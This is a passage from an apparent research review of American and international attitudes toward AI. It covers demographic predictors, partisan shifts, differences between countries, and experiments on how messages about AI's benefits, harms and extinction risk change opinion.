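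Practitioners and the public also disagreed over copyright. Among practitioners, 31% thought companies should be free to train AI on protected work without consent, compared with 4% of the public. Practitioners benefit from easy access to data, and people whose writing or pictures are included in it usually receive nothing.

### Executives and employees

A similar divide exists between executives and employees. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI in their jobs. Batchelder (2026) reports in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* that 85% of executives were at least somewhat optimistic about AI's effect on their organisation, compared with 56% of employees.

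Executives were also more willing to defer to AI. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives said they trust AI more than their own judgment, as did 34.8% of the 1,547 managers but only 16.3% of the 2,952 employees who manage nobody. Executives more often said they check AI's output before using it (81% against 71%), yet they were 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted.

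Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the report, thinks the difference is partly due to the work each group does. AI is good at the summaries and general answers that leaders need, but it often makes mistakes in the details their staff handle. Executives also have less to fear from it. In separate interviews, Charter's researchers found that workers who got better at using AI became more aware of how much of their work it could do without them.

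Charter asked about the organisation, not about society or the respondent's own job. An executive and an employee could both expect AI to cut costs by a fifth but disagree about whether that is good, much as Brauner's experts and public disagreed about the destruction of jobs. The survey also left out people who do not use AI at work, who may well be less hopeful, and it measured executives' stated trust in AI, not whether they follow its advice.

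Employees appeared more hopeful than leaders in a July and August 2026 survey of 3,000 executives and 3,000 employees by Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services. Accenture reports that leaders had become more measured about growth and hiring in the year ahead, while employees were optimistic and nearly two-thirds felt secure in their roles. A survey that asked about different things could still be right to find leaders more hopeful, because an executive can expect AI to help the company and still plan for a slow year.

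## Who is hopeful and who is worried

No large group of Americans is as hopeful about AI as the experts Pew surveyed. In 2024, 56% of those experts expected AI to be good for the country. In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel a similar question about society. Asian Americans were the most hopeful group, at 30%.

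| Group | Good for society | Bad for society | Good for them personally | Bad for them personally | Use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 22% | 36% | 29% | 27% | 50% |
| Women | 11% | 43% | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| Aged 18–29 | 14% | 48% | 20% | 37% | 66% |
| Aged 30–49 | 17% | 39% | 26% | 30% | 61% |
| Aged 50–64 | 18% | 38% | 24% | 28% | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 15% | 35% | 17% | 28% | 23% |
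| Lower income | 14% | 40% | 17% | 32% | 41% |
| Upper income | 23% | 33% | 34% | 24% | 66% |
| Asian Americans | 30% | 24% | 41% | 20% | 70% |
| Republicans | 19% | 37% | 25% | 29% | 49% |
| Democrats | 14% | 43% | 21% | 33% | 50% |

The remaining respondents expected the good and bad effects to be equal or were unsure. Asian Americans stood out even after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education, though its figures for them cover only English speakers.

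Tables like this show who is worried but not why, and most research on the subject has the same limit. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12.4% on survey experiments.

### Gender and age

Gender is the most consistent demographic predictor of attitudes toward AI. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 American adults from a commercial panel in May 2024. In a regression that controlled for education, income, party, religiosity, views on science and experience of AI, women's support for developing AI was 0.36 points lower than men's on a seven-point scale. Gender was the only demographic trait linked to all four attitudes they measured. Castelo and Ward surveyed 400 online workers for *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential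 Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and found that women were about 10 points less comfortable than men, on a 100-point scale, with AI that diagnoses disease or drives a car.

Women's lower use of AI used to be a plausible explanation. In 2024 men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots, and by 2026 that gap had closed. But the gap in hope had not: 22% of men and 12% of women expected good effects in 2024, against 22% and 11% in 2026. (Men still use chatbots daily more often, 27% against 20%.)

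Castelo and Ward think women see more risk in AI because they see more risk in general. They trace this difference to prehistoric hunting and child care, an explanation their data cannot test. Palm and colleagues cite worries about discrimination and the scarcity of women in the companies that build AI.

Age differences are much less consistent. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) summarises earlier studies from several countries in which younger people were more optimistic. In the United States, young adults are now the most pessimistic age group, although they use chatbots the most. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows that their excitement had also dropped by June 2026.

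Fear of losing jobs is an obvious reason for young people's pessimism about AI, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that this fear is growing. But *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that young adults had also grown more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI would do for patients' health, even though medicine is where the abundance narrative is strongest. If the affect heuristic is at work here, fear about jobs could also make young people doubt the promise of cures.

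Only 15% of Americans aged 65 and over expect AI to be good for society, about the same share as among those under 30. But older Americans are more likely to be unsure (21%, compared with 8% of those under 30).

### Education, income and jobs

Better-educated people tend to view AI more favourably. In 2018, support for developing AI was 28 points higher among American college graduates than among those with no more than a high-school education. Palm and colleagues found a much smaller link after they accounted for other traits. Each step up in education was associated with 0.08 points more support, and education had no clear link to concern about particular uses of AI.

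Pew found that upper-income Americans are twice as likely as lower-income ones to expect a personal benefit from AI. But Palm and colleagues found no significant link between income and support for AI among otherwise similar people, and those with higher incomes were slightly more concerned. Richer people may be more hopeful largely because they have more education and use AI more.

There is less evidence on job exposure. Neither Palm and colleagues nor Castelo and Ward included people's occupations in their analyses. Income is a poor substitute, because a well-paid programmer may be more exposed to AI than a badly paid cleaner. The income group that uses chatbots most is also the most hopeful, which is odd if people worry mainly because AI can do their work. People in this group may expect AI to make them more productive rather than replace them, or they may have savings to fall back on.

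### Faith in science and trust in institutions

The best evidence on general attitudes comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses provisional data from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, interviewed from 2024 on. Flanders and Nungsari trained a model to predict whether each person rated AI as good or bad for humanity, based on that person's answers to nearly 300 other questions on subjects such as religion, immigration and government.

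The strongest predictor was whether people think science and technology make the world better or worse. Flanders and Nungsari fitted separate models for each country, and this question was among the ten best predictors in at least half of the runs in 20 of 24 countries. Gender, the next most consistent predictor, met that standard in only five.

Still, these answers together leave much of the difference in opinion unexplained. Given one person who called AI good and one who called it bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the science question, the figure fell only to 75%, because the other answers contain much of the same information.

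Palm and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States. They asked people whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. Each point of optimism on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.22 points more support for AI, so support would differ by about 1.3 points between the most and least optimistic people, nearly four times the gender gap. They call this measure "trust in science", but it captures optimism about what science does, not trust in scientists' honesty.

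Liking technology in general may be too similar to liking AI to explain why people like AI, although many people who welcome vaccines or solar panels could still fear a technology that makes decisions. These results also do not show where faith in science comes from or whether a campaign could increase it.

Trust in institutions is not consistently linked to views of AI, perhaps because both trust and distrust can make people favour it. People who trust their government may expect it to keep AI under control, while people who think officials are corrupt may welcome AI as a replacement for them. Flanders and Nungsari describe both possibilities but could not test them. In their data, confidence in institutions went with favourable views of AI in some groups. But once the model controlled for other variables, confidence in government and in political leaders was sometimes associated with an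 unfavourable view.

Flanders and Nungsari found that people's values and social position explained little of their opinion of AI. They sorted respondents into 11 groups by these traits, without looking at their views on AI. Among people with an opinion, the share who called AI good ranged from 49% in a group of religious traditionalists to 62% in a group of secular individualists. Three other religious groups were at about 60%, and the most secular and liberal group was at 54%. Group membership accounted for 0.7% of the variation in opinion.

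### Use and knowledge

People who use AI like it more. In Palm and colleagues' survey, users of writing tools such as ChatGPT scored 0.86 points higher on support for AI development than similar people who had not used one, more than twice the gap between men and women. Users were also less concerned, but only by 0.26 points.

Using AI may show people that it is helpful, or people who already like AI may be the ones who try it. A single survey cannot separate the two. Pew found that 60% of Americans who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, and many others cited privacy or accuracy, so attitudes clearly affect use to some degree. To measure how use affects attitudes, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they start using AI, or give access to a randomly chosen group.

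National trends suggest that using AI does not by itself make people hopeful. The share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in the year to February 2026, but the share who expected AI to be good for the country or society was 17% in 2024 and 16% in 2026. Using AI may still have made individuals more hopeful, but bad news could have offset the effect.

Americans who had heard a lot about AI were more hopeful than those who had heard a little, but no less worried. In the first group, 29% expected to benefit personally, compared with 17% in the second, while 31% of both groups expected to be harmed. Most of the difference was in the share of people who were unsure, 12% in the first group and 24% in the second.

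People can hear a lot about AI without understanding it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI can be more receptive to using it, and argue that this is because AI seems more magical to them. This is consistent with Pew's finding, because someone can be keen to try a chatbot and still expect AI to be bad for society. But it suggests that explaining how AI works could make some people less eager to use it, which is another problem for the deficit model.

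### Conservatism and party

Castelo and Ward (2021) linked conservatism to aversion to AI in five studies. In the first, each additional standard deviation of social conservatism was associated with 0.13 standard deviations less comfort with AI that diagnoses disease and 0.19 less with driverless cars, after controlling for age, gender, income and education. Conservatives also saw these uses as riskier. In the second, 417 people rated how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks. More conservative people trusted it less with consequential tasks, such as flying a plane, but not with trivial ones, such as judging jokes.

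In their third study, Castelo and Ward randomly assigned 502 people to judge either a driverless car or a music recommender. Conservatism was associated with greater perceived risk for the car (0.27 standard deviations) but not for the music recommender. They concluded that conservatives are more sensitive to threats and so more averse to AI when a mistake could do serious harm. But they could randomise only the task and not people's politics, so the design cannot show that conservatism causes the aversion. The associations were also small, and in the second study the one for consequential tasks was only 0.04 standard deviations.

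The last two studies tested moral reframing, or arguing from values the audience already holds. Some participants read that medical AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, an appeal to purity, which conservatives are thought to value more than liberals do. Others read that it would make health care fairer. Conservatives' support averaged 6.76 with the purity text and 6.51 with the fairness text, but the comparison included only 54 conservatives, so the difference could easily be chance. Liberals were less supportive with the purity text, averaging 7.07, than with the fairness text, averaging 7.90.

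Castelo and Ward then recruited 200 conservatives and added appeals to tradition and patriotism to an argument for medical AI. Support was 6.23 among those who read this version and 6.26 among those who read one about fairness and care, so the conservative version worked no better. The result does not show that the arguments failed to persuade, because everyone read some argument for medical AI.

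Pew's early national surveys were consistent with the link to conservatism. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In September 2026, Pew reported that Democrats were more worried than Republicans.

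The size of the new gap depends on the question. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Democrats were only 6 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to be bad for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a 24-point gap in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The surveys put different questions to different panels seven months apart, so the figures do not show how much the gap changed over that time.

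### Why the parties changed places

A general sensitivity to threat is a poor explanation for this reversal, because conservatives' temperament is unlikely to have changed in five years. However, party and social conservatism are different things, as are disliking driverless cars and worrying about AI in daily life. Temperament could still have a small effect alongside a larger effect of party.

Castelo and Ward could not rule out a better explanation, which is that conservatives disliked the companies behind AI, such as Google and Facebook, which had a reputation for hostility to conservative views. Since then, several technology leaders have moved closer to President Trump, and opinion of AI companies has changed in the direction this explanation predicts. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans had similar levels of confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. By February 2026, 65% of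 Democrats lacked confidence, compared with 53% of Republicans. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, also describes a split since 2024 and notes that it coincided with an administration that favours deregulation.

Confidence in government changed even more. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. People seem to trust regulation more when their own party runs it. A Democrat who thinks AI is as dangerous as before may reasonably worry more if they don't trust the people regulating it.

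But Trump's return to office may not explain the whole change. Palm and colleagues found no significant party difference in concern about AI or support for it in May 2024, when Biden was still president, so the extra worry among Republicans may have started to fade before the election. However, their analysis accounted for views on how much freedom Silicon Valley should have, which may have hidden a party difference.

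Experience with AI explains little of the difference in opinion between Democrats and Republicans, since they use chatbots at almost the same rate. Most Republicans have not adopted the White House's optimism. Only 19% of them expect AI to be good for society, about half the share who expect it to be bad.

Politics also matters in Germany, at least for views on regulation. Cremaschi and colleagues analysed telephone interviews from June 2023 with a random sample of 1,506 German speakers. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate.

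### Countries

International surveys usually find more enthusiasm in Asia than in the West. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The Stanford AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, shows the same pattern, but its main international opinion figures come from Ipsos, so it is not independent confirmation. Its 2025 edition reported that 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

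The World Values Survey data suggest a smaller and less clear divide. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the 24 samples into three groups with similar values. The table gives each group's average. The last column multiplies the previous two to estimate the share of all respondents, including those who had never heard of AI, who called it good.

| Group | Members include | Had heard of AI and gave a view | Called AI good, among those with a view | Called AI good, including those who had not heard of it |
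|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 82.5% | 65.7% | about 54% |
| Mixed | Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 87.0% | 57.3% | about 50% |
| Secular and liberal | Canada, Japan, Singapore, Sweden, United States | 94.2% | 61.0% | about 57% |

The religious and traditional countries rank first when only people with a view are counted, but including those without one puts the secular and liberal countries first. Even the second ranking leaves out people who answered "don't know", and interviewers handled such answers differently in different countries.

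Sampling could explain part of the contrast between Asia and the West. Ipsos surveys people online, and in many poorer countries its respondents are more urban, educated and well-off than the population as a whole. In the United States, people like this tend to like AI. Researchers also know much less about poorer countries. In Biały and colleagues' review, 28.3% of the studies covered the United States, 8.4% covered China and 5.6% covered India.

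Sampling is unlikely to explain everything, and economic growth is another plausible cause. People who have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived have reason to expect more of both. Flanders and Nungsari cite a 2025 study by Gillespie and colleagues in which trust and acceptance of AI were higher in many emerging economies than in advanced ones. Flanders and Nungsari's own country groups fit this explanation less well, because poorer countries appear in both the most and the least favourable groups when only people with a view are counted.

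Faith in science predicts individual opinion of AI well, but it does not explain the differences between countries either. The religious and traditional countries had the lowest faith in science and the highest share of favourable views of AI. In the secular and liberal countries, people with one standard deviation more faith in science were about 14 points more likely to call AI good. The figure was 8 points in the mixed group, and there was no clear link in the religious and traditional group. Praising scientific progress may therefore be a more effective argument for AI in Sweden than in Egypt.

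Trust in institutions fits the national figures somewhat better, because the mixed group had low confidence in its institutions and the least favourable view of AI. With only three groups, the match could be a coincidence.

The type of government could affect survey answers in two ways. A state that controls the press can promote AI and limit bad news about it, which would change what people believe. People who fear the authorities may also hesitate to criticise a technology their leaders have embraced, which would change only what they tell an interviewer. Flanders and Nungsari's comparison cannot separate democracies from other states, because they grouped countries by values, not by political system, and Singapore is in the same group as Sweden.

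## Experiments on which messages change minds, 2019 to 2026

Framing experiments test how much what people read and hear about AI affects their opinions of it. Campaigners can change those messages, but they can't change a person's age or gender and may not be able to change a person's faith in science.

Messages face more obstacles outside a survey. Survey participants are paid to read texts they might otherwise scroll past, and researchers often exclude people who fail a comprehension test. Most studies measure opinions within minutes, although the effect of a single message often fades over days or weeks. Most also present only one side, so their results are a poor guide to a long campaign, which can repeat its message but has to compete with opponents.

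### When people hear both sides

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how competing arguments affect opinion in experiments published in 2007. They gave people arguments for and against limiting urban development, and for and against letting a hate group hold a rally. Other people had already rated how convincing each argument was. A strong argument usually moved opinion when people read it alone, but strong arguments on both sides largely cancelled out. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people saw it. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman spread the arguments over several weeks, and many people went with whichever side they had heard last.

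Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested competing messages about AI in a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read a sentence about how it could improve lives and solve problems, some read one about how it could disrupt lives and end humanity, and some read both. Respondents then rated their support for developing AI, funding it and not banning it, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 0 to 4.

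| Sentence added to the definition | Average support | Difference from no sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | |
| AI improves lives | 2.59 | +0.09 |
| AI brings dangers | 2.41 | −0.09 |
| Both | 2.55 | +0.05 |

One sentence raised scores by 0.09 and the other lowered them by 0.09. If these effects add up, people who read both should score 2.50, the same as people who read neither. They scored 2.55, but the difference is within the margin of error of about 0.12, so the result is consistent with the two effects cancelling out.

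It is weak evidence that the two messages cancel out, though, because an experiment must first show that each message has an effect alone, and neither sentence clearly did. The only significant difference was between the hopeful and fearful groups, at 0.18 points, or a little under 0.2 standard deviations.

Cancellation also makes polls harder to interpret. If both sides campaign hard and opinion doesn't change, their messages may have had no effect, or they may have offset each other. In the second case, opinion would move if one side ran out of money.

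### Hopeful and alarming messages

Bingaman and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to see either no picture or pictures of Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants, friendly robots, or villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures made no clear difference on their own, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful sentence and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the fearful one, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Chance probably exaggerated this gap, since these were the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each.

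Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment on an AI arms race with China, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, measured support for military investment and, separately, for cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Its patriotic message had no detectable effect on support for military investment. This is little evidence that messages about rivalry with China change public opinion, though one short text is a weak test.

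*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reported much larger effects. Each of the 2,142 American participants read that AI saves energy and helps monitor the environment, read that it uses huge amounts of electricity, or read nothing. The table shows how each text changed the average answer. The scales for beliefs and for regulation run from −100 to +100.

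| Outcome | Hopeful text | Alarming text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (unclear) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies | −4.2 (unclear) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | +11.2 | +2.3 (unclear) |
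| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 (unclear) | −9.3 |
| Willingness to pay for a chatbot | +8.0 | −4.1 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means chance could explain the effect. The −6.3 for subsidies is also uncertain, because it is statistically significant only when the analysis controls for participants' other traits.

Beliefs changed much more than policy views. The alarming text lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental effects by 29 points but raised support for regulation by only 5. People who read no text already leaned towards regulation, averaging about 42, and may have had other reasons for their view.

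Bad news also affected people's views on other subjects. Reading about electricity use made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, as the affect heuristic predicts, but reading about energy savings did not make people more optimistic about it. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the texts were not well matched, because the hopeful one concentrated on saving energy in buildings while the alarming one was about AI in general. This mismatch could also explain why the hopeful text increased support for thermostats and subsidies so much.

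Whether a text cited a scientist or a journalist, as half did each, made almost no difference. Readers of every text rated their own knowledge of AI and the environment about 4 to 5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who had read nothing. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that many readers had never tried to reconcile AI's energy use with its energy savings. No group read about both, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people have to reconcile them.

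### Wording, substance and personal stories

Critics often object to saying that an AI model "thinks" or "decides", because they fear that such human-like language exaggerates what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether it affects public perceptions, using American participants recruited online between January and May 2026. They took seven or eight pages of neutral articles on each of two topics, language models and recommendation systems, and wrote one version with human-like language and one without. After dropping people who failed a reading test, they had 718 readers across these four sets of articles and 97 readers of a fifth set, which they called "Doomsday".

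The researchers compared answers on 13 measures before and after reading, including who is to blame for AI's mistakes, whether AI will replace doctors and whether it is good for society. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For 12 of the 13 measures, the data fit the hypothesis of no difference between human-like and plain language better than the alternative, and the thirteenth was inconclusive. A very small effect, or one that builds up over years, remains possible.

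The Doomsday readers, by contrast, came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Their views on who is responsible for harm and on AI replacing workers barely changed. The results on losing control of AI were inconclusive, even though the packet was about catastrophe.

Hou and colleagues conclude that substance may matter more than style. The evidence on style is stronger because it compares randomly assigned groups. The Doomsday result only compares readers' answers before and after reading, and some readers may have guessed what the researchers expected. The questions on safety testing and loss of control also differed before and after the reading, which could partly explain any change in the answers.

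Writing a personal story about a risk may move people more than reading about it. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some participants spent about six minutes writing a story, with an AI's help, about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. Others read a ready-made story on the same subject, which was either cuts to science funding (1,007 participants) or cyberattacks on satellites (894). Writing made the risk feel closer than reading did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. It raised support for the matching policies by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites, but only 0.16 for science funding.

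Making a risk feel close does not reliably change what people want done about it. In the science experiment, the effect on policy views came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. If the same is true of AI, stories about AI may have worked better in 2020 than they would now, because most people have since heard a lot about it. This is a guess, since nobody in this study wrote about AI risk.

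### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms comes in two versions. In one, people who worry about extinction worry less about bias or fraud. In the other, talk of extinction takes up news coverage, money and lawmakers' time. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

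Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first version in three experiments with 10,800 people:

1. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from an online panel, with a balance of men and women and of political views.
2. They took real headlines and opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts differed in content but not in tone.
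3. They randomly assigned people to read five items about existential risk, five about present harms, five about benefits, or nothing.
4. They asked how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter. The first study asked only about capability, the second only about likelihood and impact, and the third about all three.

The table compares people who read about existential risk with people who read nothing.

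| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 (unclear) |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 (unclear) |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 (unclear) |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Present harms would matter (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

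The labels reflect a stricter standard of significance because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses, all registered in advance. With that many tests, about three would look significant by luck alone.

The warnings made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. In most comparisons, they also raised ratings of present harms, though usually by too little to rule out chance.

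The exception is the fall of 0.42 in how much present harms would matter. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just missing the stricter standard's cutoff of 0.05. The larger June study did not replicate the fall. Judging from the published figures, the June result has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. That rules out a large distraction effect among the June participants but not a small one.

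The May and June results also differ by more than chance easily explains. The May study included Britons, and each person rated only one randomly chosen statement per category, whereas in June everyone rated all of them. Either difference could have affected the results. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its evidence. Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in the text, where they report no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

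Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the two as about equally important if they occurred.

These experiments don't test whether extinction risk takes news coverage and lawmakers' time away from other AI issues. A person can add a worry without giving one up, but a newspaper that runs ten AI stories a week and devotes three to extinction has only seven left for other topics. Its readers might be as worried about biased software as before and still learn less about it. Similarly, a committee with time for one hearing has to choose which issue to cover.

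Warnings about extinction could also draw more attention to AI overall, and present harms might then get more coverage. To test this, researchers would have to count stories, hearings and grants before and after a surge of warnings like the one in spring 2023. The policies that followed that surge covered both extinction and present harms, so they don't settle the question.

### AI experts and legislators

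Experiments on the public may not apply to people who already know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI specialists, mostly academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) They rated nine statements about AI safety, such as whether people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, before and after reading one of four texts:

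- a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had testified to the Senate in 2023
- an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a news article from *Wired* on preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the comparison

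Concern rose slightly, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Some readers objected that their text extended trends without evidence. One compared this to assuming that computer parts will keep shrinking past the limits of physics.

The experiment could have detected only a large effect, because just 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. If two groups of that size differed by half a point on the five-point scale, a simple comparison of their answers would usually fail to detect the difference. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading makes the test more sensitive, but not enough to show that experts cannot be persuaded.

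Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. This explanation applies the deficit model to experts instead of the public, and it has the same weakness, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sample also included professional safety researchers, who know the terms and take the risks seriously.

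Surveys from a public event at Harvard in March 2026 weakly suggest that newcomers to the subject of AI risk are easier to persuade. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and a moderator raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop AI largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it.

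The event had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the study. Participants rated their earlier knowledge only after the talk, and the talk may have changed how expert they felt.

Experts' judgements can depend on how a project is run. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine that they worked for a technology company and had come to believe its best model had experiences of its own. One group also read that the project had safeguards, another read that it had none, and a third read nothing about safeguards. Across researchers and the public together, what people read about safeguards accounted for roughly 12% of the variation in support for the project, while whether they were researchers accounted for about 1%. But safeguards are part of the project, not just a way of describing it, so the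 result tells us more about what people care about than about what persuades them.

The best evidence on policymakers comes from a late 2021 experiment that measured what American state legislators did. Schiff and Schiff describe in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* how they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and some only described the think tank. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that, compared with the emails that only described the think tank, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, measured by link clicks and by webinar registration and attendance. If 10 in every 100 offices responded to the plain email, about 13 responded to either of the others.

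The difference between stories and expert information was too small to show that one worked better, and both worked better in states with less experience of AI. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about technological competition, so neither the risk narrative nor the abundance narrative had an advantage in getting attention. The recipients didn't know they were in a study, so the experiment was more realistic than a survey. But a click may come from an assistant, and clicks measure interest in AI policy rather than agreement with a particular view of it.

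### Academic tests and campaigners' polls

For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June. It mostly asked them to choose between two policies.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
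| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review of models | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Ban local data centres or allow them with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban local data centres or allow them with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

Either 63% or 21% of voters would choose a ban on more powerful AI, depending on the alternative they are offered, so a campaigner could truthfully report either figure. Similarly, support for a ban on local data centres falls by 19 points when the alternative includes rules. The AI Policy Institute reasonably concludes that many voters choose a ban to avoid having no regulation at all.

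The wording of the options probably helped the mandatory standards too. They were described as stopping AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity. Mandatory rules also beat milder alternatives, such as voluntary review, but by less. The institute presents its eight questions on federal oversight as evidence that support holds up when the wording changes, and support ranged only from 59% to 78%. But the questions mostly describe different policies, so they don't cleanly test the effect of wording. They also measure what people choose rather than whether a message changed their minds.

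In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks at work, in policing or in war. In a conjoint experiment, they then chose between two proposals whose features the researchers varied at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or companies, and was either national or international.

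Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. This 12-point lead was about four times as large as the lead for government over companies or for international over national rules. In China the preference for safety was too small to rule out chance. When the AI Policy Institute's closest question asked whether to focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities, safety review led by 50 points, 69% to 19%. Both studies found a preference for safety, but they differ on how strong it is. People in the conjoint experiment had just read about benefits as well as risks, and had other features to weigh. They also came from seven countries, though the preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States.

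Lundgren and Tallberg also compared highly educated, high-income people in professional or managerial jobs with everyone else. This group favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, but favoured government over companies more strongly. Few people in the group have unusual influence over AI.

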